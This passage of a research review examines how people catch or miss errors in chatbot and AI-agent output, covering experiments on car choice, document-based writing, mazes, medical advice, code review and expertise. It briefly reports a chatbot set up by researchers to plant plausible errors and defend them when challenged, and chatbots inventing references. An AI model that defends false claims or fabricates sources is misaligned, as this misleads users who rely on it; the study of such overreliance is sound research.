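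Testing outside the chat could also explain an apparent conflict between the two sets of records. Biswas and Lin found the most questioning in technical help, which presumably includes a lot of programming, while Anthropic found less questioning when people made things such as code. If a user tests code elsewhere and returns to say "this line is wrong", Biswas and Lin would count that as challenging the answer, but Anthropic might count it only as refining the result. Anthropic also grouped documents with code, and writing had the fewest scrutiny-heavy conversations in Biswas and Lin's records.

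### Choosing a car

Experiments can show whether people pursuing a goal miss errors, because the researchers know which answers are false. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to imagine that they ran a delivery service and had to choose between two cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, while others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

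Each person made five choices. The last included the Toyota 4Runner, because the AI tool often got its cargo space wrong. The instructions specified the space with the rear seats folded down, but the tool tended to give the space with the seats up, which made a very roomy car look like the one with the least room.

On the first four choices, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people with the AI tool took less than half as long (1.6 minutes per choice compared with 3.4). On the last choice, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

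None of the 51 people with the AI tool caught the error. The 47% who chose the right car were the 24 who happened to get a correct answer from the tool. The other 27 got a wrong answer, and all of them chose the wrong car. People who pasted in the original question mostly got the wrong answer, while people who put it in their own words tended to get the right one.

With only 27 people in the group, there would be about a 6% chance that nobody caught this error even if one person in ten normally would. But the result is still striking because the answer listed an unusually small cargo space for a large car, which was a clue that it was wrong. People using the AI tool also rated its results just as reliable as people using the search engine rated theirs.

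Under the checking rule, the participants had little reason to look for clues. Spatharioti and colleagues paid everyone $4 whether or not they chose well, so participants lost no money by missing an error and could save time by not checking. Someone spending their own money on a car might be more careful. The first four choices may also have taught people that they could rely on the tool.

People using the search engine compared several pages to find an answer, so some checking was part of the work, while people using the AI tool could skip it. This may explain much of the difference between the groups, whose goals were the same.

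A second experiment, with 120 people, shows that people choosing a car can be prompted to check. Everyone used an AI tool to make three choices, the last of which again involved an error. For some people, the tool marked figures in red if the underlying model had given them a low probability. On the last choice, 26% of people who saw no marks chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who also saw green marks on other figures.

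Without the marks, people who asked the tool for a full comparison followed up equally rarely on right and wrong answers (2 out of 19 in each case). With the marks, 5 out of 24 followed up on a right answer and 15 out of 31 on a wrong one. The marks might help less with an ordinary chatbot, because the researchers had set up the tool to use the correct figures if people asked again. A chatbot that treats the seats as up may well repeat the mistake.

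### Writing from a document

People did much better in an experiment where they had to write something. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions staff might ask the personnel department, for example about maternity leave or booking hotels. Each person wrote eight replies with access to a company document, averaging about 550 words, and an AI-suggested reply they could copy, edit or ignore. Half the suggestions were hallucinations that sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

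People used some of the AI's text in 92% of replies when the suggestion was sound and in 13% when it was a hallucination. If we count leaving out a suggestion as calling it false, their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.5, about twice that of the people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment who got payments and feedback. The estimate is rough, since people may also leave out a suggestion because it's badly written or they prefer their own words. The suggestions came from Flan-T5-XXL, which is older and much weaker than the models in today's chatbots, so some of the hallucinations may have been easy to spot.

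The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the results were so different.

| | Choosing a car | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| What people had to produce | A choice between two cars | A reply that agreed with a document |
| Where they could check | Another search | The document, next to the suggestion |
| When the AI was wrong | Mainly on the last of five tasks | On four of eight tasks, in random order |
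| Result | All 27 people who got a wrong answer relied on it | People used 13% of false suggestions |

People in both experiments were using answers to finish a task, so that alone can't be what makes people miss errors. In the writing experiment, though, a reply was good only if it agreed with the document. Participants were told this, and also that the AI could be wrong and they should verify its suggestions. Checking was therefore part of the task, as it is for someone whose goal is to judge an answer. The document was also short, so checking was quick and likely to succeed, which under the checking rule would make it worthwhile whatever the goal.

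Participants rejected most of the false suggestions, but they still wrote worse replies when the AI's suggestion was a hallucination. Ashktorab and colleagues scored each reply on six yes-or-no questions about its accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Replies averaged 5.77 when the suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was a hallucination.

Hallucinations may have lowered the scores by misleading people or by giving them no help. But the questions with false suggestions were different from those with sound ones, and some of them may have been harder. For example, the document didn't say how many days of maternity leave an employee gets, so the best reply was to admit not knowing and send the person to their manager. The researchers scored only the replies people submitted after seeing the AI's suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the difference in scores the hallucinations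 caused.

Some people included both the AI's false answer and the correct one in their reply, which a true-or-false test wouldn't reveal. For a question about hotel bookings for personal travel, the AI wrongly said that employees could pay with the company credit card. One person copied this sentence and then added the correct rule, which was to pay with a personal card. They either didn't notice the conflict or didn't want to delete what the AI had written.

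Another person first wrote that they didn't have the information, but after seeing the AI's suggestion, they replaced this with a confident false statement about losing benefits. Similarly, people with a chatbot in the film experiments hardly ever said "I don't know".

Ashktorab and colleagues also tried three ways of making people think harder: having them write their own reply first, having them read the document first, and highlighting the parts of the document that resembled the suggestion. None of these clearly reduced the use of false suggestions. The study had only 34 participants, and they were already leaving out most of the false text, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

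### The same answer with different goals

None of the studies discussed here randomly assigned people to different goals while giving them the same answer. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate cover goals as varied as choosing a car, diagnosing an illness and planning a trip, but the researchers usually varied the answer or the information that came with it, such as sources, hedges or warnings. In one study, people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip, but these tasks call for different answers, so the effect of the goal can't be separated from the effect of the answer.

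Comparing separate experiments can't show whether a user's goal affects how many errors they catch. The tasks involving ratings of AI answers, car choices and letters to staff also differ in subject, difficulty, payment and how easily people can check for errors, and any of these could explain a difference in the number caught. The conversation records have the same problem, because users choose their own goals and different goals lead to different kinds of answers.

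The car experiment comes close to a direct test. None of the 27 people who saw the false answer while choosing a car rejected it, even though it contained a visible clue. But the researchers didn't show the answer to anyone whose only task was to judge its accuracy. If most people given that task had spotted the mistake, the goal of choosing a car would be a likely explanation for why the others accepted it. If they had missed it too, the problem would be that people don't know how much a Toyota can hold.

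## Are answers to harder tasks checked more or less?

In experiments, people accept more false answers when a task is harder, but this doesn't show that difficulty itself makes them check less. Answers to hard tasks are often hard to check, and when researchers made an AI's mistakes obvious, people rejected them even on the hardest tasks. Programmers have similar trouble checking code when AI writes more than they can read. Many also run tests, which is quicker than reading but misses some errors that reading would catch.

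### Hard to do, hard to check, or just long

A task can be "complex" because it is hard to do without help, because its answer is hard to check, or because its answer is long. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

| | Doing it unaided | Checking the answer | Length of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up 40 receipts by hand | Easy but slow | About as slow as adding them up again | One number |
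| Proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check | Very hard | Quick | Often long |
| Planning a three-day trip | Easy | Many small searches for prices and opening hours | A page or two |
| Making a large change to a program | Hard | Minutes with good tests, days by reading | Thousands of lines |

An expert might need weeks to check a proof written in ordinary prose, but the answers to some hard tasks are easy to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked language models to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg". They estimate that people expect the average person to fail at this about 97% of the time. Yet anyone given the answer "acknowledgements" can confirm it by crossing off the letters.

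Two wrong answers to the same question can differ in how hard they are to catch, so *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models give in to pressure, treats the effort needed to check an answer as a property of the claim rather than the task. For example, given the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4, someone who checks only the first equation will catch the error in "x = 8, y = 3" but miss the one in "x = 6, y = 4", which fails only the second equation.

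### Why difficulty works in both directions

Zhou and colleagues found that people who judged chatbots' answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions. Those answers need more checking because chatbots get more of them wrong. In the study, models from 2020 to 2023 gave fewer correct answers on addition, anagram, geography, science and editing tasks as the questions became harder for people. The models also failed at some very easy questions, so a user who checked only the hard ones would have missed errors. These error rates are now out of date.

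One reason may be that a user's own answer is less useful for spotting the chatbot's mistakes when the question is hard. Suppose a user and a chatbot each get 95% of easy questions right and make their mistakes independently. When they disagree and one of them is right, the chatbot is wrong half the time. Now suppose the chatbot gets 80% of hard questions right and the user 50%. The chatbot makes four times as many mistakes as on easy questions, but when the two disagree and one is right, it is wrong only 20% of the time. A user who can't check any further would do well to defer to it, but would then accept more false answers than on easy questions. This could also explain why Johnson's participants relied so much on wrong advice about X-rays that were hard to judge.

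A small pilot study in Germany suggests that people feel least able to check the answers that are most likely to be wrong. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports on students and staff at one institute who were surveyed three times over about six months. Of the 23 participants in the last round, 74% said they use AI for difficult problems, 57% for simple problems and 48% for complex ones. Participants also answered four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. About 95% got the simplest problem right and 48% the hardest.

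*On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), an earlier report from the same project, found that 86% of participants felt able to verify a solution to a simple problem and 59% a solution to a complex one. The group was small, so the difference is only about six people. These figures also measure whether participants felt able to check a solution, not whether they did.

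### Finding the way out of a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. The AI wasn't a chatbot, but using mazes let the researchers change how hard the task was and, to some extent, how hard the suggestion was to check.

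The easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Half the people in the first experiment saw only the AI's suggested exit, so they had to find their own way through the maze to check it. The others also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

When the route wasn't highlighted, people accepted far more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones. The published estimates seem to be differences in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion rose about fiftyfold, as they would if the acceptance rate went from 2% to 50%, though the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 13-fold to 240-fold. Highlighting the route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard mazes it cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion to about a sixth of what they were without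 highlighting.

This fits the checking rule. The highlighted route saves a lot of effort on a hard maze but little on an easy one, because a person can solve an easy maze almost as quickly as they can check whether the route crosses a wall.

In two further experiments, the researchers kept the mazes equally hard and changed only how the AI presented its route. Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than highlighting the route did, and were no better than showing no route. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw the blue routes accepted a wrong suggestion, even though these were the hardest mazes. With so few people and only about three wrong suggestions each, the true rate may not be zero. Still, people don't accept false answers just because the task is hard.

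Making the suggestions easier to check also seems to have helped more than paying people more. In a fourth experiment, raising the payment for each correct answer from $0.01 to $0.50 cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 2.5, while highlighting the route cut them by a factor of about 12.

These experiments measured which suggestions people accepted, not whether they tried to check them. Someone who gets lost in a large maze and guesses will agree with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time. Some of the extra overreliance on larger mazes may therefore come from people who tried to check the answer and failed.

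### When the answer is longer

A longer answer has more statements that could be false. If each statement has a 1% chance of being false, an answer with 10 statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 200 has about an 87% chance. In ten minutes, a user can also check a smaller share of a longer answer.

But a longer text doesn't always make checking harder. Before they used mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried questions about Wikipedia passages, which were one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version. They stopped early because the effects didn't look large. Many people with the longer passages said they had skimmed or searched them, so the extra four paragraphs probably added little work.

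*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge 15 chatbot answers to reasoning questions, each 42 to 150 words long. In seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. People caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium-length ones and 31% in long ones. They were also good at accepting true answers of medium length, so their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 for medium answers, 0.3 for long ones and roughly zero for short ones.

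The peak in the middle could easily be an accident. Answers of different lengths came from different questions, and with only seven false answers, one or two obvious errors could have produced the peak. Even the "long" answers would fit on a phone screen, so we can infer little from the result about a twenty-page report.

### Quizzes, summaries and a trip to Copenhagen

People often use chatbots for tasks that involve many small claims and several rounds of questions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people from two universities clicked, scrolled, typed and copied during three such tasks. They had instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to include plausible errors and defend them if anyone objected.

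| | Quiz | Article summary | Trip plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank items by how much they would help someone survive on the moon or in a desert | Summarize a 700-word article about sneezing | Collect information for a trip to Copenhagen |
| Planted errors | A wrong ranking, with false reasons such as matches being vital on the moon | 11 altered details, such as sneezing flushing out cells instead of particles | 20 false details, such as wrong prices or places outside Copenhagen |
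| Intended way to check | Common sense | The article | A web search |
| Measure of overreliance | How much worse people ranked the items with the chatbot than without it | Share of the errors that stayed in the summary | Share of the errors that stayed in the plan |

Overreliant people behaved differently in the two tasks. In the trip task, people who kept many errors often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually taking whole paragraphs without editing them. People who kept few errors pasted less and sometimes revised the text afterwards. In the summary task, overreliant people scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks, while others changed particular words and sentences. In both tasks, some people with low overreliance began by reading the task page carefully.

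In the quiz, overreliant people kept returning to the chatbot's ranking as they placed the items. Others read it once and then ranked the items themselves. Nine people instead hesitated and then typed follow-up questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They were skeptical and tried to verify the answer, but they asked the same chatbot that had made the mistake. One participant wrote that "it convinced me".

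Some of these links would almost always appear, whether or not people noticed errors. A person who pastes whole paragraphs also pastes the errors in them, and a short summary will contain fewer errors than a long one. The researchers also told people to use the chatbot and limited each task to 15 minutes, so some people may have pasted text to save time, not because they believed it.

We can't tell from these results which task led to the most overreliance, because the scores aren't comparable. A score of 0.5 on the summary means that half the errors survived, while 0.5 on the quiz means halfway between the least and most overreliant participants. People did rank the quiz items worse with the chatbot than without it, which shows that the false answers did harm. But Liu and colleagues used pilot studies to make all three tasks suitable for 15 minutes with the chatbot's help, and didn't set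 out to make one harder than another.

### Reading code or running it

Reading someone else's code can take more effort than writing it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that this is true even of a 200-line program, because the reader has to work out the author's logic before judging whether it's correct. AI agents, which can take actions such as editing files, may change thousands of lines at once.

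Programmers can avoid some of this reading by running tests, which compare what a program does with what it should do, but tests don't seem to have replaced reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code written by agents. Even so, 56% said they inspect the changed lines, and 63% compare the code with what they asked for. Only 38% rely on automated tests. Many of these developers may read the parts that look important and skip the rest.

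Developers may rely more on running the code when the task is unfamiliar. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes 2025 research in which 75% of professional developers read every line of AI-written code, while those working on unfamiliar tasks watched what the program did instead. If this pattern holds, difficulty changes how people check as well as how much, and researchers who measured only reading would mistake the change in method for carelessness.

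Reviewers also say they test more when AI wrote the code. For complicated parts of a proposed change, 65% of respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they would run or inspect tests if the author was an AI, compared with 52% if it was a person. More said they would rewrite part of the code themselves if the author was an AI (21% compared with 11%). More than half said they would trust a human author's reasoning, but only 15% said they would trust an AI's code because it had passed the tests.

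They have good reasons for this caution. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), running the code didn't reveal some faults, and only participants who had set aside time to read it caught them. One participant gave up on a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) points out that when the same model writes the code and the test, it may make the same mistake in both. For example, if both wrongly apply a shop's discount after tax, the code will pass.

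In an extreme case, nobody read the code an AI agent wrote. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change to 189 files in a program of 717,000 lines, with no tests that could show whether the result was right. The agent wrote a specification, which its human operator skimmed, and then compared its own code with that specification 17 times. These comparisons may have removed many errors, but they couldn't reveal a mistake in the specification.

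Usage records also show that people supervise a smaller share of an agent's actions on complex tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

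A smaller share can still mean more supervision per task. If a simple task takes three actions and a complex one takes 100, people would be involved in about three actions in the simple task and 67 in the complex one. In Anthropic's coding tool, users also interrupted the agent more often as tasks became more complex. Most of these interruptions may not have been checks, though. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

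### Harder tasks with equally easy checks

None of these studies cleanly tested whether difficulty itself makes people check less, which would require making a task harder without making its answer harder to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a large experiment with chatbot-style answers, varied whether the answers were right and whether they came with explanations or sources, but not how hard the questions were.

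The mazes with highlighted routes are the closest test, because people could check a suggestion by following a line. Even with highlighting, the published estimates imply that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 25 times as high on medium mazes as on easy ones. People may have given up sooner on mazes that looked harder, but larger mazes also had smaller squares and probably longer routes, which would have made a wall crossing harder to spot. The blue routes might have kept checking about equally easy in a maze of any size, but the researchers used them only in the hardest mazes.

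## Do subject matter and the user's own knowledge make a difference?

How hard a task is depends partly on what the user knows. A question about a drug dose is hard for most patients but easy for a pharmacist. The subject can also affect how worried people are about errors. In the largest experiment to compare subjects, people were a little more doubtful of a medical answer than of answers about gardening or mathematics, but they showed no sign of being better at telling true medical answers from false ones. Knowing a subject well probably helps more, although it can make a false answer seem so familiar that the user doesn't check it.

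### Risk and knowledge

Medicine and film trivia differ in two ways that could affect how many errors people catch. Medicine alerts people to risk more than film trivia does, because a wrong dose can injure someone. People also know more about some subjects than others, so a film fan may spot the wrong director at once but have no idea whether a dose is right.

People who know a subject may question fewer false answers but recognise more of the ones they question, and these two effects can cancel out. Suppose a film fan questions 60% of false medical answers and recognises 30% of those as false, but questions only 20% of false film answers and recognises 90% of those. The fan catches 18% of the errors in both subjects. A researcher who counted only the errors caught would conclude that the subject makes no difference.

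Blanchard and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed varied the kind of content within one experiment. Researchers who treated a subject as risky usually studied only that subject, as in a trial of warnings in which medical students made diagnoses. Such a study can't show that medicine makes people more careful. If participants question 40% of the medical answers, the subject may be the reason, but the participants may also be careful people, or the answers may look odd. To show that the subject is the reason, researchers would have to give comparable people answers on a less risky subject in the same experiment and find that they question a smaller share.

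At least two experiments outside the review did compare subject areas, one published in 2024 and the other in October 2026, a few months after the review.

### A plant, a block and a blood pressure drug

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. Each person saw one question with either a true or a false answer, looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. About 4,100 of them also saw some indication of how confident the chatbot was, and the ratings in the table come from this group.

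| | Gardening | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How to care for a snake plant | How fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with a force of 4 newtons | The usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug |
| True answer | Water sparingly, keep out of direct sun | 2 metres per second squared | Start with 100 mg twice a day |
| False answer | Water every day, keep in direct sun | 8 metres per second squared | Start with 500 mg twice a day |
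| Average rating, true and false answers together | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

People rated medical answers about 0.14 points lower than answers on other subjects. Warren and colleagues found no significant interaction between subject and correctness, meaning the drop was not significantly larger for the false medical answer than for the true one. People seem to have been more suspicious of medical answers in general, but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

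Across the whole experiment, participants barely distinguished true answers from false ones, giving them average ratings of 3.78 and 3.63. A randomly chosen person who had seen a true answer would have given a higher rating than one who had seen a false answer only about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a starting dose five times too high did little to lower people's ratings, as did a physics answer that multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

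Even after the researchers told them whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot less on the medical question than on the other two. This suggests that their doubts were partly about using chatbots for medicine at all, not only about the dose they saw.

We can't be sure that the medical topic caused the lower ratings, because the experiment used only one question per topic. Both medical answers also ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional, while the gardening answers ended with a cheerful remark about stylish plants. The referral to a professional may have made the medical answers seem less reliable. Since everyone had to rate the answer's accuracy, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have questioned it without being asked, or whether they would have looked up the dose.

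Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, 79% of whom said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and 42% for games and role-playing. But only 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject motivates them to double-check, fewer than the 52% who said they check before passing information on to others.

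A much smaller experiment found the opposite. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short advisory texts about medicine, finance and AI. They trusted the medical texts most, with an average of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. This is weak evidence, because the texts differed in more than their subject and the study didn't test whether people could spot false ones. But the texts gave only general guidance, and general health advice may well alarm people less than a specific dose. If so, the effect of medical subject matter depends on the kind of medical advice.

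### Trusting a chatbot with maths

The older experiment, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), measured a choice instead of a rating. Fifty people played a trivia game with five chatbots, each of which answered questions on one subject. Players saw the question and only the beginning of the answer, such as "I'm certain it's…", and chose whether to rely on the chatbot or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one and got none for looking it up. The score didn't affect their pay.

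| How certain the chatbot sounded | Relied on it for college maths | Relied on it for law |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Fairly certain | 58.5% | 49.6% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |

People relied on the chatbot about 7 to 9 percentage points more often for maths than for law. Results were mostly similar for algebra and maths, while those for philosophy and world religion were mostly closer to the results for law. How certain the chatbot sounded affected reliance far more than the subject did.

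Risk is unlikely to explain the difference, since people lost no more points for a wrong answer about law than for one about algebra. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of computers as good at calculating. If so, people would expect a lower chance of error (p in the checking rule) in maths. Some maths answers are also hard to check. Anyone can quickly look up a term from Jainism with a search engine, but someone who doesn't know how to test a polynomial may see little point in trying. Because the answers were hidden, the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more errors in one subject than in another.

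In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) re-examined the published figures. They point out that the maths chatbot answered only maths questions and the law chatbot only law questions, so people may have been reacting to either the chatbot's speciality or the particular questions. Of the 30 possible comparisons between two subjects at the same level of certainty, they estimate that only eight show a difference that chance wouldn't easily explain, and all eight compare maths or algebra with one of the other three subjects. The experiment therefore supports a rough divide between calculation and the other subjects, but it doesn't show, for example, that people are warier of law than of philosophy.

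### Checking health advice

*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, recruited online, about where they had looked for health information in the past year and what they did with it. Only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for this purpose cross-checked the information. We might have expected them to check most of it, given how much people say they worry about their health.

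| | Chatbots | Search engines |
|---|---|---|
| People who used them for health information | 63 | 291 |
| Cross-checked the information | 12 (19%) | 144 (49%) |
| Followed the information or advice | 30 (48%) | 184 (63%) |

The sample was only 63 people, so the true share who cross-check chatbot answers could be from about 11% to 30%. Even the top of that range is well below the figure for search engines, so the difference probably isn't due to chance.

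But this may not mean that chatbots make people careless. As in the car experiment, search engine users may routinely compare several pages, and some may count this as cross-checking. People also used the two tools for different things. Half of the search engine users had looked up medication, compared with 27% of the chatbot users, who asked about fitness about as often as about treatments. And chatbot users followed the advice less often, so some may have read an answer out of curiosity and seen no need to check it.

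When people did check chatbot answers, they mostly used Google or well-known medical websites. None of the 16 methods they described involved asking a doctor or nurse, but 40 of 132 descriptions of checking search results did. This could mean people bring less serious questions to chatbots, or they feel awkward telling a doctor what ChatGPT said.

Yun and Bickmore asked only about health, so their survey has the problem Blanchard and colleagues describe. We can't tell from it whether the 19% would have been lower for recipes.

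### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) offers only limited evidence that people are very bad at catching chatbots' medical errors. In the experiment, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems, ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. There were ten scenarios, and most people did two. They had to imagine having the symptoms, decide what kind of care they needed and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

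When given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were worse at naming conditions than people without a model, and about as good at choosing care.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% does not measure the share of errors that people missed. The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows at what point the correct answers were lost.

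| | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| By the model, given the full description | 91–99% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | Under 35% |

The first drop has little to do with detecting errors. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 conversations included more symptoms later. When a symptom is left out, the model's answer may be reasonable for the symptoms described but not for the full set.

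The second drop comes from people leaving out a correct suggestion. This is closer to underreliance, since they would often have done better to repeat more of what the model said. But they also kept many suggestions that weren't on the doctors' lists of relevant conditions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. People listed 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were relevant. If everything they listed came from the model, they dropped about 44% of the irrelevant suggestions and 31% of the relevant ones. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, of only about 0.3.

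That estimate measures how well people chose between possible diagnoses, which isn't quite the same as noticing a hallucination. A chatbot's list of three possible causes of a headache isn't false just because two of them turn out to be irrelevant.

Some of the models' mistakes would have been almost impossible for participants to notice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Without medical knowledge or a second opinion, the person told to lie down had little reason to object. Other participants found ways to test the model. One held back some symptoms and later used them to check whether the suggested conditions fitted.

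The results are also dated, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three. A model that asks better questions could prevent much of the first drop. It is less clear whether people would choose better among its suggestions, because that also depends on them. Since every scenario was medical, the experiment can't show whether people scrutinise medical answers more than others.

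### Candidates and their examiners

Knowledge should make it easier to catch errors, and the simplest way to test this is to compare people who know different amounts. Leong, Nambiar and colleagues (2025) describe a small comparison of this kind in *Feasibility of a Specialized Large Language Model for Postgraduate Medical Examination Preparation*. Twenty-one doctors in Singapore preparing for a specialist examination in anaesthesia sat a mock exam, and a customized GPT-4 marked their answers and gave feedback. The candidates and their examiners then looked for mistakes in the chatbot's responses.

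The study used "hallucination" more narrowly than usual, to mean incorrect information that could cause moderate or major harm to a patient. It called departures from usual practice that were unlikely to cause harm "deviations".

| | Candidates (67 responses) | Examiners (249 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as containing a hallucination | 10 (14.9%) | 57 (22.9%) |
| Labelled as containing a deviation | 21 (31.3%) | 168 (67.5%) |

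The difference in hallucinations wasn't statistically significant (p = .21), and Leong and colleagues conclude that experienced candidates could identify them about as often as examiners. But with so few responses, the data are consistent with examiners labelling from 2 percentage points fewer to 18 points more than candidates. The difference in deviations was large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

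These percentages don't show what share of the errors each group caught, because the candidates and examiners labelled different responses and nobody had established beforehand which ones contained errors. If 20% of the responses in each set contained a hallucination, the candidates would have missed at least a quarter of them, and the examiners would have labelled some responses that had none. If the candidates' set contained fewer hallucinations, they might have missed none.

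The result for deviations could mean that spotting subtle errors takes more expertise than spotting dangerous ones, or that examiners, whose job is to find fault, are more willing to object. Experts don't always agree on what counts as a mistake. When three examiners marked the same exam answers as poor, average or good, their agreement was only fair (κ = 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

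Even the less experienced candidates had at least 32 months of training in anaesthesia, so the study doesn't show how a first-year medical student would do, let alone a patient.

### Researchers thinking aloud

Watching people work shows more about how knowledge affects checking. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, in fields from law to psychology. Each spent half an hour on a task from their own research, thinking aloud while using a chatbot of their choice. They didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification.

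People's own knowledge often led them to check the chatbot's answers. They grew suspicious when an answer conflicted with what they knew, when a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, or when a list had fewer items than the original. One participant noticed that the chatbot had merged two items in a list from a paper and went back to the source. People who were new to a topic had fewer such clues and often didn't check. One participant said of an unfamiliar method, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful". Another accepted answers in an unfamiliar area if they sounded plausible.

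But knowledge could also reassure people. Some accepted an answer because it mentioned authors or concepts they recognised. A hallucination can easily contain familiar names, so recognising them is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Checking had a similar effect on one participant, who looked up a quotation, found it roughly right and didn't check the next two.

The purpose of the task also mattered. People looking for literature checked the sources carefully, while two of the three people looking for research ideas didn't care where the ideas came from. Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other work. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that the chatbot had confused two versions of GPT-4 but said it "kind of doesn't matter". The same person did check where the data in the paper came from, because they needed to know that.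 The checking rule recommends this kind of selective checking. Because people let some of the errors they notice pass, a researcher who counts only corrections will underestimate how many errors people notice.

The checks themselves had mixed results.

| What people did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asked the chatbot for sources | One participant asked three times and got invented references in perfect academic format |
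| Followed links | Some led to missing pages or to the wrong page |
| Searched a paper for the chatbot's wording | "Mind perception theory" found nothing, but "mind perception" did |
| Relied on a label from a research tool | One participant rejected a paper because the tool wrongly called it a systematic review |
| Recalculated an example | One participant ran the numbers in a programming tool instead of trusting the chatbot's arithmetic |

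A few people also compared answers from several chatbots, which can catch an error that only one chatbot makes but not an error they share.

Visani Scozzi and colleagues didn't plant errors, so they can't say what share of false statements people caught. Thinking aloud also misses quick decisions, such as accepting a sentence without considering whether it's true. The participants were trained to care about sources and were doing work that mattered to them, yet they often postponed checking, so other users probably do too.

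### Overconfidence in one's own field

Whether knowledge protects people depends partly on whether they use it. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015, cited in Blanchard and colleagues) found that knowledge doesn't protect against the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable because they have seen or heard it before.

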